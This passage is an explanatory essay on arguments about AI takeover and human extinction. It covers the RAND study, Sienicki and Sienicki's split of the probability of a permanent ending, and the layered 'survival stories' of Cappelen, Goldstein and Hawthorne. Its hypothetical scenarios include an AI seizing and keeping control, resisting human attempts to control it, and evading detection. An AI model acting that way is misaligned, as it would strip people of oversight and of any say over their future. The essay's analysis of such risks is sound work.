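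The study is less informative about takeover, since an AI could rule people while still depending on them. The order of events also matters. RAND considered an AI that attacks people who are still free to hide and resist. A comment on the Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that an AI already in control would have no need to hurry. This makes extinction look easier after a takeover, but it gives no reason to think that takeover itself is easy.

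The study also has the limits of any human search for mechanisms. The team looked only at dangers that were already familiar, so finding three scenarios unconvincing could not establish the hypothesis, though one convincing scenario would have refuted it. This affects the study's practical advice less. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. Each measure would remove something that many different plans might use, including plans nobody has thought of.

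### Serious harm and a permanent end

A story about AI can describe a disaster without showing that it would lead to the story's ending. Sienicki and Sienicki examine this gap in their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, where they go through the ways safeguards against AI could fail and consider what each failure would lead to. They consider three outcomes: every human dies, civilisation collapses and can never recover, or people permanently lose any real influence over the future. They insist that evidence of great harm is not by itself evidence for any of these.

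To keep the two apart, they split the probability of a permanent ending:

P(permanent ending) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent ending without a catastrophe)

Here *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three endings after a catastrophe. If, for illustration, a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and *Q* were 90%, the first part would be 1%. The second part covers a gradual loss of influence without any dramatic event. Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures of their own because they think nobody has the evidence for them.

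They warn that a fall in *Q* can make the world look more fragile when it has become safer. Suppose people would recover from eight of ten equally likely catastrophes. If new safeguards prevented five of those eight, people would recover from three of the remaining five, and *Q* would fall from 80% to 60%.

Permanence also needs its own argument. If people had not recovered fifty years after a disaster, that would not prove that they never could. The same applies to takeover, which requires *lasting* control. Most scenarios describe in detail how an AI gains control, but not how it would keep control if people tried to take it back. *AI 2027* deals with this in its darker ending by having everyone die. The need to explain permanence is one reason discussions of takeover so often turn into discussions of extinction.

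Sienicki and Sienicki arrange claims about AI by their distance from direct evidence. Mechanisms that people have observed, such as agents using tools, are closest. Plausible extrapolations from these are further away, and the scenarios' permanent endings are furthest. They recommend studying the steps that researchers can measure, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and how often they then stop it. Results for present systems may not hold for better ones, but a critic and a believer could at least find out which steps of a scenario they disagree about.

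### Asking how humanity would survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), turn the demand for a mechanism around. Accounts of how AI would destroy humanity strike people as speculative, they observe, but so might accounts of how humanity would survive. They think there are four main ones:

- Scientific obstacles prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
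- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals give it no reason to destroy people.
- Extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals arrives, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

Each has its own difficulties. AI has been improving quickly, with a lot of money and talent behind it. A ban would require rival countries to agree to it and keep to it for thousands of years. Even an AI that cared nothing about people might compete with them for resources or resist their attempts to control it. Detection depends on fallible people and switches, and developers tend to treat any gain in safety as a reason to build something more powerful.

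Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail, so they multiply the chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed already:

| Chance that each layer works | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 66% |

They think the difficulties make it unreasonable to be 90% confident in every layer, and that the risk is therefore at least about 5%. For example, someone who gives the first two layers together an 80% chance must be at least 75% confident in the other two to keep the risk at or below 5%. The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are judgements. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says, there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

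Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of destruction over a few thousand years, which raises the result because small dangers accumulate. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 2% over 20 years but 63% over a thousand. Their broad definition of survival lowers the result. It includes a future in which AI systems run the world's governments and leave people free in their private lives. That future is a takeover, so the chance of takeover could be higher than the chance of destruction.

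### Whether the two demands are symmetrical

If believers must explain how an AI would win, it seems only fair that doubters explain how people would. Either side can make almost any outcome look likely by breaking it into many alternatives and breaking the opposing outcome into many necessary steps. Sotala lists routes to disaster, any one of which is enough, while Cappelen and colleagues list layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent it.

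However, a takeover requires an AI to do something that works, while survival requires only that every attempt fails, and an attempt can fail for reasons that nobody planned or foresaw. In 1945 no one could have described how the world would get through the next eighty years without a nuclear war, yet it did. Failing to tell a convincing survival story is therefore only weak evidence against survival, for much the same reason that failing to tell a convincing takeover story is weak evidence against a takeover.

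People cannot be expected to foresee the plan of an AI much cleverer than they are, but they should be able to describe their own plan for defending against it. If the people responsible for stopping a hostile AI have looked hard for a reliable way to do it and found none, that is more worrying than their failure to guess the AI's plan. The lack of a defence plan does not show that they would lose, because they might still improvise one or have AI tools that find a defence they had missed.

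How much doubters must explain also depends on what they doubt. Someone who thinks that no hostile superintelligence will ever exist can rely on any of the first three survival stories and support them with ordinary evidence about technology, politics and how AI systems behave. A doubter who grants that an AI is hostile and more capable than its opponents can rely only on the fourth story, which includes the idea that people could "just unplug it".

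A company that proposes to build such an AI should have to show why it will be safe, unlike a member of the public who merely doubts the danger. Engineers who want to open a bridge have to show why it will stand, even if nobody has described exactly how it would fall.
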